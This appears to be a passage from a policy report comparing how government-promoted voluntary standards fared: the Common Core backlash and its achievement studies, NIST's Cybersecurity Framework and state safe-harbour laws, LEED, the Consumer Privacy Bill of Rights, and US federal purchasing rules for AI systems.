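The Fordham Institute published a second review, *The State of State Standards Post-Common Core* (Friedberg, Barone and colleagues, 2018). Two teams of subject experts looked through the standards of all 50 states and set aside those with only minor rewording. They scored the most heavily changed standards out of 10, along with those of states that had never adopted the Common Core, for a total of 14 states in English and 10 in mathematics. The Common Core itself scored 9 in both subjects. Indiana scored 8 in English and 7 in mathematics, Oklahoma 7 and 5, Tennessee 5 and 7, and Missouri 4 and 5.

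Friedberg and colleagues found that most states had kept the Common Core or a close copy, but that most of those that made substantial changes ended up with much weaker standards. The usual summary, that analysts found few major departures, is therefore accurate for the country as a whole but not for several of the states that started over.

The Fordham scores measure the quality of a state's standards, not their similarity to the Common Core. Texas, which never adopted the Common Core, also scored 9 for its mathematics standards. The institute had generally supported the Common Core, as Ujifusa points out, so it may have scored a state badly for deliberately choosing a different approach.

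Both reviews came out before Florida adopted its replacement for the Common Core. Tampio (*Whatever Happened to the Common Core*, 2021) argues that Florida did not really get rid of the standards, because its first English standard still requires pupils to cite evidence for their reasoning. One shared requirement is weak support for that claim, since many English teachers would ask for this anyway.

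### Why a new name helped

Illinois kept the wording of the standards and changed only the name, according to Education Week's *Despite Controversy, Most States Continue to Use Common Core* (2017). A new name helped politically because many voters disliked what they associated with the old one. In the 2014 polling experiment, leaving out the words "Common Core" raised support by 15 percentage points. *Common Core State Standards* explains that governors wanted to show voters they were protecting the state's right to set its own standards. Their repeals usually changed less than their speeches suggested.

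Less than six months after defending the standards in a speech, Oklahoma Governor Mary Fallin signed the 2014 repeal. She said the standards had become too divisive (Danilova, 2017, *Common Core used widely, despite continuing debate*).

Keeping the text also saved schools a lot of work. Arlene Crum, a former director of mathematics for Washington state, told Piedmont Exedra that during a review she had urged officials to stay with the Common Core. Districts had spent ten years matching their teaching materials to it, and teachers could use resources from across the country. Wisconsin officials kept the standards partly because of the effort teachers had put into learning them.

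Publishers, testing companies and trainers had also invested in the standards. One study listed in the American Educational Research Association's *Trending Topic Research File* describes a network of about 3,200 organisations that arose to spread the standards and supply materials for them. Patashnik's theory predicts that people who have invested in a reform will defend it. These groups had more reason to defend the text of the standards than the Common Core name, because a publisher can sell much the same book after a state renames its standards.

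Renaming the standards did not satisfy committed opponents, who could see from the new documents what had been kept. Minding the Campus' *Trump Talks Bigly on Common Core* (August 2025) still complained that the president had not ended the standards.

### The shared tests lose their members

PARCC, one of the two groups of states that developed tests with federal money, had 24 member states and Washington, D.C. at its height (Ujifusa, 2015, *Tough Choices for PARCC as States Drop Out*). Only six states and D.C. planned to give its test in the 2015–16 school year. Smarter Balanced, the other group, had 14 states that year, while 27 states used tests they had written themselves or bought elsewhere (Ujifusa, 2015).

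The federal government spent $180 million developing the PARCC exam. PARCC transferred its questions to the school chiefs' association in 2017 and later disbanded. In January 2019 New Mexico's new Democratic governor, Michelle Lujan Grisham, kept a campaign promise to drop the exam. In *New Setback for PARCC as Another State Abandons Test*, Gewertz (2019) expected only Illinois, D.C. and some schools run by federal agencies to be giving the full test by the next spring.

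The test's questions stayed in use longer than the test itself. From 2015 states could license some of them and add their own, as Colorado and Louisiana did. Education First's *What Happened To State Tests* (2018) found that 40 per cent of states still used questions from one of the two groups. But PARCC's share of this material was shrinking. New Meridian, the nonprofit that managed PARCC's questions, was also writing new questions, and Education Week (2019) expected the new ones to make up most of what states licensed by spring 2020.

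Smarter Balanced lost fewer members than PARCC and then stabilised. It had 12 states in 2019 and 11 in October 2025, when D.C., one of PARCC's last members, joined (Smarter Balanced, 2025).

### Why tests were easier to abandon than standards

In *The Politics of the Common Core Assessments* (Education Next, 2016), Jochim and McGuinn explain that standards on their own threaten nobody, but tests produce scores that officials can use to judge people. The waivers tied the tests to teacher evaluation, so the unions opposed the tests while continuing to support the standards.

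The tests also caused practical problems. They took longer than the old ones, had higher pass marks, and were taken on computers, which many schools did not have. Some parents thought the tests were unsuitable for their children's age or a waste of time.

Leaving a testing group was a convenient concession for a governor under pressure. The tests were plainly part of a federally funded national effort, so dropping them looked like a move against the Common Core, but teachers could keep using the same standards. Mike Cohen, then Achieve's president, said many of the states where opposition had emerged made this compromise. Jochim and McGuinn thought it might satisfy moderate critics, though not the most determined ones.

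Few people had a personal reason to defend the tests. The tests' supporters were mainly officials, foundations and reform groups, whose work did not depend on what happened in schools. Jochim and McGuinn argue that the foundations and advocacy groups focused on persuading policymakers and did too little to win over parents and teachers.

Paying for tests every year probably made leaving easier too, because states could stop at each budget. Even New Meridian's multi-year contracts let states opt out annually. A standard, by contrast, stays in force until somebody votes to change it. Each departure also made the shared tests less useful to the remaining members, since a main attraction of the tests was that states could compare results.

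The quality of the tests seems to have mattered less. Education First found that it was not a prominent factor in many states' choices.

### Congress bans the incentive

In December 2015 Congress replaced No Child Left Behind with the Every Student Succeeds Act. States must still have "challenging" academic standards, but they do not have to submit them to the education secretary for approval. Office of Senator Murkowski's *Myth vs. Fact* reproduces the provisions on standards. Federal officials may not:

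- use grants or contracts to require, direct or control a state's standards, tests or curriculum
- make a grant, an advantage in a grant contest or a waiver depend on a state's adoption of particular standards
- spend money under the act on endorsing or developing a curriculum
- spend money under the act on a national test, unless a law specifically authorises it
- punish a state for withdrawing from the Common Core

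The ban on making grants depend on standards is much stricter than the constitutional limits on coercion. Under section 7906a of title 20 of the U.S. Code, an education official may not "condition or incentivize" funding in this way, however small the reward. The ban covers the Common Core by name and any other standards "common to a significant number of States", so a future administration could not avoid it by renaming the standards. Congress put a similar ban in the law on career and technical education.

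The act also made teacher evaluation systems optional for states, according to the Senate's education committee (HELP). This removed the condition that had done much to turn teachers against the tests.

The backlash therefore did more lasting damage to the incentive than to the standards. Race to the Top had already awarded its grants, but the waivers had still discouraged states from leaving. Few states left once federal pressure ended, which suggests that it wasn't all that kept the standards in place. The number of repeals rose only from five in early 2015 to eight in January 2017, and part of that increase may come from different ways of counting.

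### What changed in classrooms

Teachers' answers in surveys suggest that they changed what they taught. The Common Core asks pupils to read more nonfiction. In fourth grade, the share of teachers who emphasised fiction was 25 percentage points higher than the share who emphasised nonfiction in 2011, but only 8 points higher in 2015. In eighth grade, the gap fell from 34 points to 16. These figures come from Tom Loveless's *Reading and math in the Common Core era* (Brookings, 2016).

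*The Unintended Effects of the Common Core State Standards on Non-Targeted Subjects* (Arold and Shakeel, 2021) found that the standards lowered achievement in subjects they did not cover, such as science and social studies. Teachers reported spending less time on these subjects, which suggests that the standards affected the school day and not just official documents.

How well teachers used the standards depended partly on training. *Improvements in Math Instruction and Student Achievement Through Professional Learning* (Allensworth, Cashdollar and Gwynne, 2021) linked training on the standards in Chicago to better mathematics teaching and results. Confusion persisted elsewhere, and in 2018 the Fordham Institute still had to explain that high school English teachers did not need to abandon classic literature.

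### Effects on achievement

Researchers have mostly measured achievement with the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test given to a sample of pupils in every state. Song, Yang and Garet note in *Longitudinal Outcomes Study* that all 50 states and D.C. adopted new standards between 2007 and 2015 to prepare pupils for college and careers. Researchers therefore cannot use any state to see what would have happened without the new standards.

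*Effects of States' Adoption of College- and Career-Ready Standards on Student Achievement* (Song, Yang and Garet, 2019) dealt with this by comparing states that had to change a lot with states that had to change little. Song, Yang and Garet worked at C-SAIL, a federally funded research centre. They counted a state as more affected if its old standards were less demanding than the Common Core or less similar to it. They then tested whether scores in the more affected states departed further from their earlier trend than scores in the other states did. They found a statistically significant negative effect in fourth-grade reading. The estimates for eighth-grade reading and for mathematics in both grades were also negative (Education Research Report's *Effects of College-and Career-Ready Standards on Student Achievement* (2019)).

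Chalkbeat's *Nearly a decade later, did the Common Core work* (2019) describes the study's design and its main weakness: both groups of states adopted new standards. If the standards had raised scores by two points everywhere, both groups would have gained equally and the study would have found no effect. The result is good evidence that a bigger change in standards did not bring a bigger improvement, but weaker evidence about the effect of the Common Core as a whole.

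*Does the Common Core Have a Common Effect* (Bleiberg, 2021) compares pupils in states that put the standards into practice early with pupils in states that did so later. Bleiberg found a gain in mathematics of 0.04 to 0.10 standard deviations and no detectable effect in reading, as quoted by the John Locke Foundation (2021), a critic of the standards. A gain of that size would move a pupil from the middle of the national ranking to between the 52nd and 54th percentiles. Economically advantaged pupils gained a lot, but Bleiberg detected no benefit for disadvantaged ones.

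The two studies may be compatible. Bleiberg estimated an initial effect, before states that started later had caught up, while Song and colleagues followed scores until 2017. An early gain in mathematics could have faded, or the states that started early may have been better prepared.

Loveless called the project a failure in the subtitle of his 2021 book, *Between the State and the Schoolhouse*. In 2015 he had found that fourth-grade reading scores were 0.03 to 0.04 standard deviations higher in states that invested strongly in the standards than in states that had not adopted them. *A Nationwide Analysis of Common Core*, a conference paper, reports that his 2016 update found similar results regardless of the level of implementation. In Brookings' *Measuring effects of the Common Core*, Loveless warned that the estimate depends on the year a researcher assumes the standards began to affect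 pupils.

Together, these studies make a large average improvement unlikely, but they are consistent with a small gain in mathematics, a small loss in reading, or no effect.

### Whether weak results or politics did more damage

Political opposition hurt the Common Core more than weak results did, mainly because it came first. Indiana, South Carolina and Oklahoma voted for repeal in 2014, before most states had finished a full year of testing under the standards. The C-SAIL results appeared later, in 2019, and Bleiberg's article in 2021. Abt Associates attributed the repeals largely to pressure from people who thought the standards infringed on local control.

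Politics may also have made the results worse. Hess argues in Education Week (2022) that partisanship deprived the standards of the support they needed in Republican and closely divided states. This is plausible but hard to test, because states with fierce political fights also differed in other ways.

Weak results have mattered more since then. Townhall's *Education Scorecard Ignores Common Core Disaster* (2026) criticises a report on falling scores for barely mentioning the standards. Between 2009 and 2024, the average NAEP mathematics score fell by three points in fourth grade and nine in eighth. These figures cannot establish that the Common Core caused the decline, since the same period includes the pandemic and the spread of social media among children. But supporters had promised better results, and without clear gains they have a weaker case for the standards when a state next reviews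 them.

### Detail, drive and durability

Research on education standards provides three headings for these results: detail, drive and durability. Detail can be taken as how precisely a standard specifies what people should do, and drive as the pressure on them to do it.

The Common Core's precision had mixed effects on its survival. Some of the most precise requirements were the easiest to lose. The original English standards specify how difficult pupils' reading should be in each grade and how to measure that difficulty. Friedberg and colleagues describe "a marked retreat" from such requirements. New York and South Carolina ask for "grade-level" texts without defining them. But the precision also gave publishers and districts something definite to build on, and their investment later made the standards expensive to replace.

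Incentives and pressure helped win adoption but were a poor guide to what would last. Tennessee, Florida and Georgia all won large Race to the Top grants and later replaced the standards, while Wisconsin won nothing in the main contest and kept them. Up to 2015, states that had won grants seemed more likely than others to keep the standards, so the money may have delayed some departures without preventing them. Schools and teachers faced consequences for low scores, which put more pressure behind the tests than the standards, but states abandoned the tests sooner.

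The scheme's main gap is that it does not cover who bears the burden. The same federal programme promoted the standards and paid for the tests, but for teachers a new standard mostly meant changing their lessons, while bad test scores could threaten their jobs.

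## Case comparisons: cybersecurity, green building and consumer privacy

Few voluntary standards that governments promote provoke a mass revolt like the one against the Common Core. Three others that had official backing in the same years did not. Business groups that had fought cybersecurity standards came to praise NIST's version. Timber and plastics companies campaigned against LEED, a rating system for green buildings, and won concessions, but LEED survived. President Obama's Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights attracted too little support to become law.

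### A voluntary standard that business defeated

NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a guide to managing the risk of computer attacks, began with a failed Senate bill. The 2012 bill would have set voluntary standards for privately owned critical infrastructure, such as power grids and chemical plants. Republicans and the US Chamber of Commerce called the standards a back door to regulation, Treasury & Risk (2012) reported. Senator Jay Rockefeller replied that the sponsors had already moved to a voluntary approach after long talks with the Chamber, according to Next TV's *Rockefeller 'Baffled' by Chamber Opposition to Cybersecurity Bill*. In August the bill won a majority but not the 60 votes needed to end debate, according to Dark Reading's *While federal officials plea for legislation*.

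The Chamber's campaign came before the standards existed, so it was not a backlash as defined here. But it shows that calling a standard voluntary may not reassure firms that expect a regulator to make it compulsory later.

President Obama then acted alone, issuing *Executive Order 13636* (2013), which gave NIST a year to write a framework with public comment. He told three departments to recommend incentives for adopting it and asked purchasing officials whether to build security standards into government contracts. The order gave agencies no new power to regulate, but those that already regulated infrastructure had to report whether they could base requirements on the framework. The Chamber, which had feared something close to this, called the order "unnecessary", according to Defense Daily.

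NIST published the framework in February 2014, after working with hundreds of organisations. That December, the Congressional Research Service noted that none of the major bills in the previous two Congresses had proposed giving NIST this role. By then, the administration had reviewed existing regulations and concluded that they were adequate when combined with voluntary partnerships. Some critics feared government intrusion and others thought the order added little, but the private sector's response was largely positive.

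The U.S. Chamber of Commerce changed its position within a few years. Its *Letter supporting S. 1353* backed a bill for NIST to develop voluntary guidelines with industry. Congress passed the bill in 2014 as the Cybersecurity Enhancement Act. In 2016 comments to NIST, the Chamber praised NIST's cybersecurity framework for recommending practices without "presuming to tell companies how to use them", and urged the next administration to support it.

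This fits the prediction that people resist a standard less when they help write it. But regulators had also declined to turn the framework into new rules, which removed the Chamber's main objection. Because both happened at about the same time, the Chamber's change of mind does not show which mattered more. The Chamber may also have valued the framework as an argument against regulation.

### How federal agencies came to use it

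The original framework grouped its recommendations under five functions: identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. Federal agencies already had to report on their computer security each year under a law called FISMA. Officials first organized the questions for agencies' technology chiefs around the five functions in 2016, according to CISA's *FY 2016 CIO FISMA Metrics*. The Department of Homeland Security and its partners did the same with the measures that inspectors general used to audit each agency.

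Agencies were therefore reporting in the framework's terms before anyone required them to use it. Liu argues that this made the later change easier, because agencies already had the officials and audits they needed.

In May 2017 President Trump's *Executive Order 13800* said that each agency head "shall use" the framework and gave agencies 90 days to report their plans. According to Liu, agencies that did badly risked having the White House budget office question or cut their requests for technology spending. The framework remained voluntary for private companies.

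President Trump, a Republican, strengthened the Cybersecurity Framework, which his Democratic predecessor, Barack Obama, had commissioned. Yet Trump opposed the Common Core, another policy people associated with Obama. The most likely reason for the difference is that few voters had heard of the framework, so attacking it offered little political reward. Both parties also wanted better protection against foreign hackers.

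The order changed agencies' legal duties faster than it changed their security. In May 2018 officials assessed 96 agencies and rated 71 of them at risk or at high risk, partly because those agencies had not adopted elements of the framework. These findings appear in *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2022), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress.

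### How many companies use it

NIST had counted about 1.6 million downloads of the framework by October 2021. NIST's *Celebrating Two Years of CSF 2.0!* (2026) reports more than 3 million views and downloads of the second version, released in 2024, and says that millions of organisations have embraced it. These figures show wide interest, but a download does not show that anyone changed a security practice, and one company can account for many downloads.

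GAO found little better evidence of how widely the framework had been adopted. The federal government divides critical infrastructure into 16 sectors and assigns one or more agencies to help protect each. By November 2021, eight years after the executive order, agencies had determined the extent of adoption in only three sectors. They had taken first steps toward doing so in four others and no steps in the remaining nine. Agencies told GAO that the framework's use was hard to measure partly because it is voluntary.

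Defence was one of the three sectors. As of June 2020, about 95 per cent of defence contracts, excluding those for off-the-shelf products, had a clause requiring suppliers to follow a related NIST standard, Special Publication 800-171. The Defense Department had matched that standard to the framework's functions and used the clause to measure adoption. The clause clearly reached most of the industry, but the figure does not measure how many suppliers complied. In 2019, the department's inspector general had found that officials did not consistently track compliance.

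The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had evidence that the use of recommended security controls rose by about 32 per cent among 146 water utilities that asked for a technical assessment. These utilities had volunteered, so they were probably keener to improve than the thousands that had not.

The framework has clearly lasted across the economy as a text and a name, and federal audits and contracts still support it. Its effect on security inside private companies is far less certain.

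### Safe harbours in Ohio and other states

Ohio offered companies a different reason to adopt the framework. *Carrot Beats Stick* (Curtiss, 2026) traces the idea to a 2012 data breach at the insurer Nationwide, which led to five years of investigations by regulators and state attorneys general. During the settlement talks, nobody could say what counted as "reasonable security", although most laws required it. Mike DeWine, then Ohio's attorney general, assembled private-sector experts, who proposed giving firms an economic reason to improve their security instead of trying to scare them.

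The resulting law took effect in November 2018. Under the Ohio Revised Code's *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs*, a company can qualify for the defence as follows:

1. The company writes a cybersecurity programme, maintains it and complies with it.
2. The programme must reasonably conform to a recognised framework. The list includes NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, several other NIST documents and the international ISO 27000 family. Firms in regulated industries can use certain federal rules, such as those for health data.
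3. The programme must suit the company's size, activities and resources, the sensitivity of its data, and the cost of security tools.
4. When a framework changes, the company has a year to catch up.

If criminals then steal personal data, the company has an affirmative defence against tort claims (civil claims for harm) that blame the breach on poor security. In such a defence, the defendant offers facts that defeat or reduce the claim even if the accusation is true. The company would have to prove that its programme qualified.

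Curtiss describes the protection as effective immunity from civil lawsuits, but The Akron Legal News points out that the law does not specify what effect the defence has at trial. A company deciding whether to pay for a better programme therefore has to guess how judges will treat the defence. The law also gives no relief from enforcement by the attorney general, although the group had wanted it to.

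Eight other states limit companies' liability after a data breach, and Nevada did so before Ohio. The descriptions and effective dates in the table come from *Reducing Your Exposure* (2026), an alert by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

| What the company must do | States | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Conform to a recognised framework | Ohio (2018), Utah (2021), Iowa (2023) | A defence against claims over inadequate security |
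| Conform to a recognised framework | Connecticut (2021) | No punitive damages, except after gross negligence or wilful misconduct |
| Conform to a recognised framework and have fewer than 250 employees | Texas (2025) | No exemplary damages, which punish the defendant |
| Follow the payment card industry's standard, or encrypt data if it takes no cards | Nevada (2010) | No damages for a breach, except after gross negligence or intentional misconduct |
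| Use reasonable safeguards and notify people of a breach | Oklahoma (2026) | A defence under the state's breach law, and no civil penalties |
| Avoid gross negligence and wilful misconduct | Tennessee (2024), Nebraska (2025) | No liability in class actions |

Only five of the nine states with safe harbour laws require a company to conform to a recognised framework to qualify. In Tennessee and Nebraska, a company can avoid class actions without adopting any standard, so legislators there seem to have cared more about limiting lawsuits than spreading good practice. Even in Ohio, a company can qualify without using the Cybersecurity Framework. The number of safe harbour laws is therefore a poor measure of the framework's use.

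Some people have opposed these laws for protecting companies too much. In 2024 Florida's legislature passed a similar bill by 81 votes to 28 in the House and 32 to 8 in the Senate, but Governor Ron DeSantis vetoed it (Florida Senate, *CS/CS/HB 473*, 2024). He wrote that such broad protection could make Floridians' data less secure, McKnight's Senior Living reported. Future victims of a breach can rarely organise, but here a governor objected on their behalf that the state would be asking too little of firms in return for the protection.

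### The fight over a mandate for water systems

Organised resistance did appear when the federal government tried to make cybersecurity compulsory for water systems. In March 2023 the EPA issued a memorandum requiring cybersecurity checks in the periodic audits of public water systems. Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa sued, joined by two national associations of water suppliers. According to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Bird Glad Biden Administration Withdraws Water Rule* (2023), the requirement would have significantly raised water prices in small and rural systems. A federal appeals court suspended the memorandum in July, and the EPA withdrew it in October, Cybersecurity Dive reported. The agency still encouraged states to review security voluntarily.

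The EPA had been offering utilities voluntary cybersecurity assessments without such a dispute. Iowa's own cybersecurity safe harbour took effect in July 2023, while the state was fighting the federal mandate in court. State officials there evidently accepted a reward for better security but not a federal order to check it. The lawsuit also concerned whether the EPA had followed the proper procedure, so dislike of compulsion was not the only issue.

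Binding rules survived in other sectors. After a ransomware attack shut down the Colonial fuel pipeline in May 2021, the Department of Homeland Security ordered operators of critical pipelines to report attacks and take protective measures, and it later imposed similar duties on railways. The Chamber had therefore been right that the government might not always rely on voluntary standards, although these duties came through separate orders.

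### LEED and the campaign by timber and plastics companies

LEED (Leadership in Energy and Environmental Design) comes from a nonprofit, the US Green Building Council. A building earns points for features ranging from low water use to bicycle parking, and the total determines whether it receives a basic, silver, gold or platinum certificate. *Repurposing the Wheel* (Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues, 2023) describes LEED as widely adopted in North America.

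Governments helped LEED spread by using it for their own buildings and by offering tax breaks. Washington State passed a law in 2005 requiring LEED silver for many publicly funded buildings, and in 2010 the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal property, set gold as its minimum for new buildings. In Nevada, the tax breaks rather than the standard caused trouble. The state offered developers large reductions in 2005, but legislators cut them back two years later because big casino projects qualified and the state stood to lose far more revenue than expected.

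The main opposition came from industries whose products LEED disadvantaged. Builders could earn a point for using certified wood only if it was certified by the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), which environmental groups had helped to found. Many American timber companies instead used the Sustainable Forestry Initiative, a rival scheme their industry had created. Builders could still use wood from those companies, but it didn't earn the point.

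Some governors sided with timber companies. In December 2011 Governor Paul LePage of Maine ordered that green building standards for state buildings give equal credit to wood certified under FSC and rival standards. Governor Nathan Deal of Georgia issued a similar order in August 2012. Neither order explicitly banned LEED, but both effectively excluded it from new state buildings because it did not meet this condition. In 2013 North Carolina's legislature passed a law against rating systems that disadvantaged building materials made in the state. These measures applied only to public construction, so private developers could still use LEED.

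Plastics and chemical companies also opposed a draft of LEED's fourth version, which would have rewarded builders for avoiding certain chemicals, including some used in vinyl products. The American Chemistry Council, their trade association, helped form the American High-Performance Buildings Coalition in 2012 and lobbied federal officials to stop favouring LEED. The Green Building Council postponed its members' vote on the new version until 2013, when they approved it.

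The campaign's main success in Washington was getting a competitor recognised. Congress had already used a defence law for 2012 to restrict military spending on LEED gold and platinum certificates. In October 2013 the GSA recommended that federal agencies choose between LEED and Green Globes, a rival rating system with support from timber and plastics companies. LEED lost its favoured position but remained an approved option.

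The Green Building Council later made peace with both industries. It agreed in 2014 to work with the American Chemistry Council, and in 2016 it began testing a way for builders to earn the point using wood certified by the FSC's rivals. This concession addressed much of the timber companies' original complaint.

LEED kept its name and most of its content, but governments dropped some of the rules that favoured it. It is still widely used across North America, but that does not show how many public buildings it lost in Maine or Georgia, where the orders applied. The state measures were a backlash in the full sense, because organised groups tried to reverse an existing policy and partly succeeded. Unlike in the revolt against the Common Core, the main opponents were companies with a product to sell, and a change to one credit could satisfy many of them.

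### A privacy standard without a buyer

In February 2012, the Obama administration published the Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights, a set of seven nonbinding principles on matters such as people's control over their personal data and companies' duty to keep that data secure. The administration wanted companies, privacy groups and other interested parties to turn the principles into voluntary codes of conduct, and Obama promised to work with Congress to make the principles law.

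In 2015 the White House released a draft bill that would have allowed the Federal Trade Commission to enforce the principles. It included a safe harbour for companies that followed a code of conduct the commission had approved. Industry critics called the bill an excessive burden on innovation, according to Liu, while consumer groups said it was full of loopholes and would override stronger state laws. No member of Congress sponsored it.

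Liu attributes the different fates of the cybersecurity and privacy standards to what the government could control. The government could order its own agencies to use the Cybersecurity Framework and ask its suppliers to do the same, but it "isn't Facebook's customer and doesn't fund Google's IT budget". The administration needed a new law to bind companies across the economy, so it depended on a divided Congress.

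This explains well why the privacy principles did not spread through contracts, but it is less convincing about why the bill failed. The cybersecurity bill of 2012 also failed, although the government bought plenty of computer equipment. Privacy rules also threatened the many internet companies that earned money by collecting data for advertising, and these companies had little reason to want limits on its use. A company could want the Cybersecurity Framework for its own sake, because better security mostly protected it from criminals.

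Besides purchasing, governments can use legal protection as an incentive. A Tennessee privacy law passed in 2023 gives companies a defence if their privacy programme reasonably conforms to NIST's Privacy Framework, a voluntary guide from 2020. The defence is useful because the same law creates privacy duties that companies could be accused of breaching. The federal administration had the idea of a safe harbour in 2015, but there was no general federal privacy law to make it valuable.

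### The cases side by side

| | Common Core | Cybersecurity Framework | LEED | Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who adopts | States | Companies, and federal agencies under orders | Developers and governments that build | Companies |
| Main incentive | Grants and waivers | Contracts and, in some states, safe harbours | Public building rules and tax breaks | Little beyond reputation; a safe harbour proposed in 2015 |
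| Who bears the cost | Schools, teachers and taxpayers | Companies and agencies | Builders, taxpayers, and suppliers whose products earn fewer points | Companies that profit from personal data |
| Visibility to the public | High, through lessons and tests | Low | Moderate: people see the plaque but not the credits | Low at first, because few companies took it up |
| Rival standards | States' own standards | Several, which safe harbours often accept too | Green Globes, and rival wood certificates within LEED | State laws and companies' own policies |
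| Source of opposition | Conservative activists, then also teachers and progressive critics | Business groups, before publication | Timber, plastics and chemical companies, with allies in government | Industry and consumer groups |
| Outcome | Much of the text survived; the shared tests and federal incentive mostly did not | Text and name lasted; federal use became compulsory | Wide use continued, with concessions and a recognised rival | The bill never reached Congress |

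The cases support the idea that visible burdens matter more than the form of the incentive. Governments used purchasing power to promote both the Cybersecurity Framework and LEED, but only LEED favoured some suppliers' products over others in a way the suppliers could easily measure. Opponents also behaved much as the theory of backlash predicts when companies bear the cost. They lobbied for equal treatment, weaker wording or an alternative, and held few mass protests.

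The safe harbour laws probably met less opposition because they accepted several frameworks, so a company that disliked NIST's version could qualify with another. In the LEED dispute, opponents had a rival standard to support, so governors could reject LEED without appearing to reject green building. A government that accepts several standards from the start may avoid a fight, but it makes adoption of any one of them less meaningful.

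### What three cases cannot prove

These three cases were chosen with their outcomes already known, so they cannot show how often promoted standards provoke a backlash. They were also well-known federal initiatives or large commercial schemes, and standards that fail quietly get little attention. The main political disputes over all three took place between 2011 and 2015, when Obama was president, so the cases provide little evidence of how the same standards would fare in another political climate.

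The comparisons also don't isolate the effect of visibility. The Common Core differed from the Cybersecurity Framework in its adopters, its subject, its connection to children and how easily the public could see it. Parents might have fought an invisible change to schools just as hard if a campaign had told them about it.

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance is evidence against the pattern. Banks began joining this voluntary group in 2021 and promised to align their lending with climate goals. Republican officials publicly attacked climate-related finance, and states such as Texas passed laws against doing business with companies that boycott the fossil fuel industry. The largest American banks left the alliance around the start of 2025, and it closed that October. One would have expected at most quiet bargaining over the wording of the commitments, because ordinary customers hardly saw the work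 and the banks had agreed to the commitments themselves.

American governments had not rewarded the banks for joining, so the alliance is not a test of adoption incentives. It still shows that a technical standard that gets little public attention can become a political target. Oil and gas companies stood to lose from it, and politicians could easily connect it to a larger dispute about climate policy. Anyone judging the risk to a standard should look in advance for an industry that stands to lose and a larger dispute the standard could be drawn into, because people can always find some group that felt threatened after a backlash has happened.

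The national drinking age, which *Dole* allowed Congress to promote with highway money, shows that a visible burden does not always lead to repeal. The burden was obvious to every 19-year-old who could no longer buy alcohol, yet all the states had complied by 1988, and none has reversed the change. The people affected were young, voted less than older people and regained the right within a few years. A visible burden may therefore lead to repeal only when enough people bear it for long enough to fight it.

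## Laws, contracts and uptake: how AI risk frameworks are spreading

US federal and state governments have tied rewards and duties to AI risk frameworks, but few of these put much pressure on companies to adopt one. Texas offers a legal defence to firms that follow the AI RMF or a similar guide. California and New York require developers of the most advanced AI models to explain how they use outside standards. Federal purchasing helped spread the Cybersecurity Framework, but purchasing rules for AI have made little use of the AI RMF, and the White House has redirected them towards American products and politically neutral AI models.

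### Federal purchasing rules since 2024

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issues memoranda on how agencies should buy and use AI. The memoranda bind agencies, not companies, so they affect companies through their contracts with agencies. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (2025), a law journal article, calls such documents "intermediate instruments" because they turn broad principles into procedures that officials can follow.

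In March 2024 the Biden administration set minimum practices for AI that could affect people's rights or safety. That September, OMB's *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2024) extended them to contracts. Agencies had to obtain enough information from vendors to monitor these systems. That information could include the source of the training data, known limitations and performance for different demographic groups. Where appropriate, contracts also had to require the results of tests for algorithmic discrimination.

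The AI RMF had a small part in this. OMB's memorandum recommended it as a source of "advice and best practices", alongside the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. OMB was firmer about NIST's testing programme for facial recognition, telling agencies to have vendors submit their systems to it where practicable. An agency can read a test score much more easily than it can judge how well a company manages risk.

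The Trump administration replaced both memoranda on April 3, 2025. OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) told agencies to buy as much American AI as the law allows, protect government data and avoid depending on a single vendor. It does not mention NIST or the AI RMF.

The other new memorandum, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), kept a good deal of risk management. It applies to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect such things as people's rights, safety or access to services. An agency that uses such a system must:

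- test it before putting it into use
- write an impact assessment and have somebody outside the development team review it
- monitor it for poor performance and harm
- train the people who operate it
- keep a suitable degree of human oversight
- offer people a human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate
- let users and the public comment on it, where appropriate

Agencies had a year to document these practices and must stop using any high-impact system that does not comply. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice that would increase risk or seriously obstruct critical operations, but the agency must normally publish a summary of each waiver.

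The imaginary hospital that worked through the AI RMF's functions before buying its sepsis software would already have done much of this. So agencies may be following part of the framework without using its name, much as Illinois kept the text of the Common Core under a different title. But testing and monitoring are common advice, so the resemblance does not prove that NIST influenced the list.

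### From discrimination tests to political neutrality

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that sets two "Unbiased AI Principles" for the large language models (the AI systems behind chatbots) that federal agencies buy. The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer accurately and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, forbids developers to deliberately build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as an example of an ideological dogma, according to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026).

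OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) turned the order into purchasing rules that December. A purchase goes through these steps:

1. The agency asks the vendor for at least four things: a policy on acceptable use, a document summarising the model, guidance for users, and a way for users to report answers that violate the principles.
2. If the agency needs more, it can ask for details such as the standing instructions that developers give the model, the results of bias tests, and any changes made to comply with the rules of another government.
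3. The contract states that the relevant requirements are material to the vendor's eligibility and payment.
4. If the model violates the principles and the vendor refuses to correct it, the agency can terminate the contract for default.

These rules apply to nearly all new purchases of language models outside national security systems. Agencies should also add them to existing contracts where practicable. The memorandum does not name the AI RMF.

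| | September 2024 | April 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main aims | Managing risks to the public, and a competitive market | Efficient buying, American products and less dependence on single vendors | Accurate and politically neutral language models |
| What vendors supply | Information on training data, limitations and performance for different groups | Enough information for an impact assessment, if the use is high-impact | Four basic items, with more on request |
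| Testing for bias | Discrimination between demographic groups | No separate bias test; agencies test performance and risk | Political slant, for example with paired questions on political topics |
| Role of the AI RMF | Recommended reading | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

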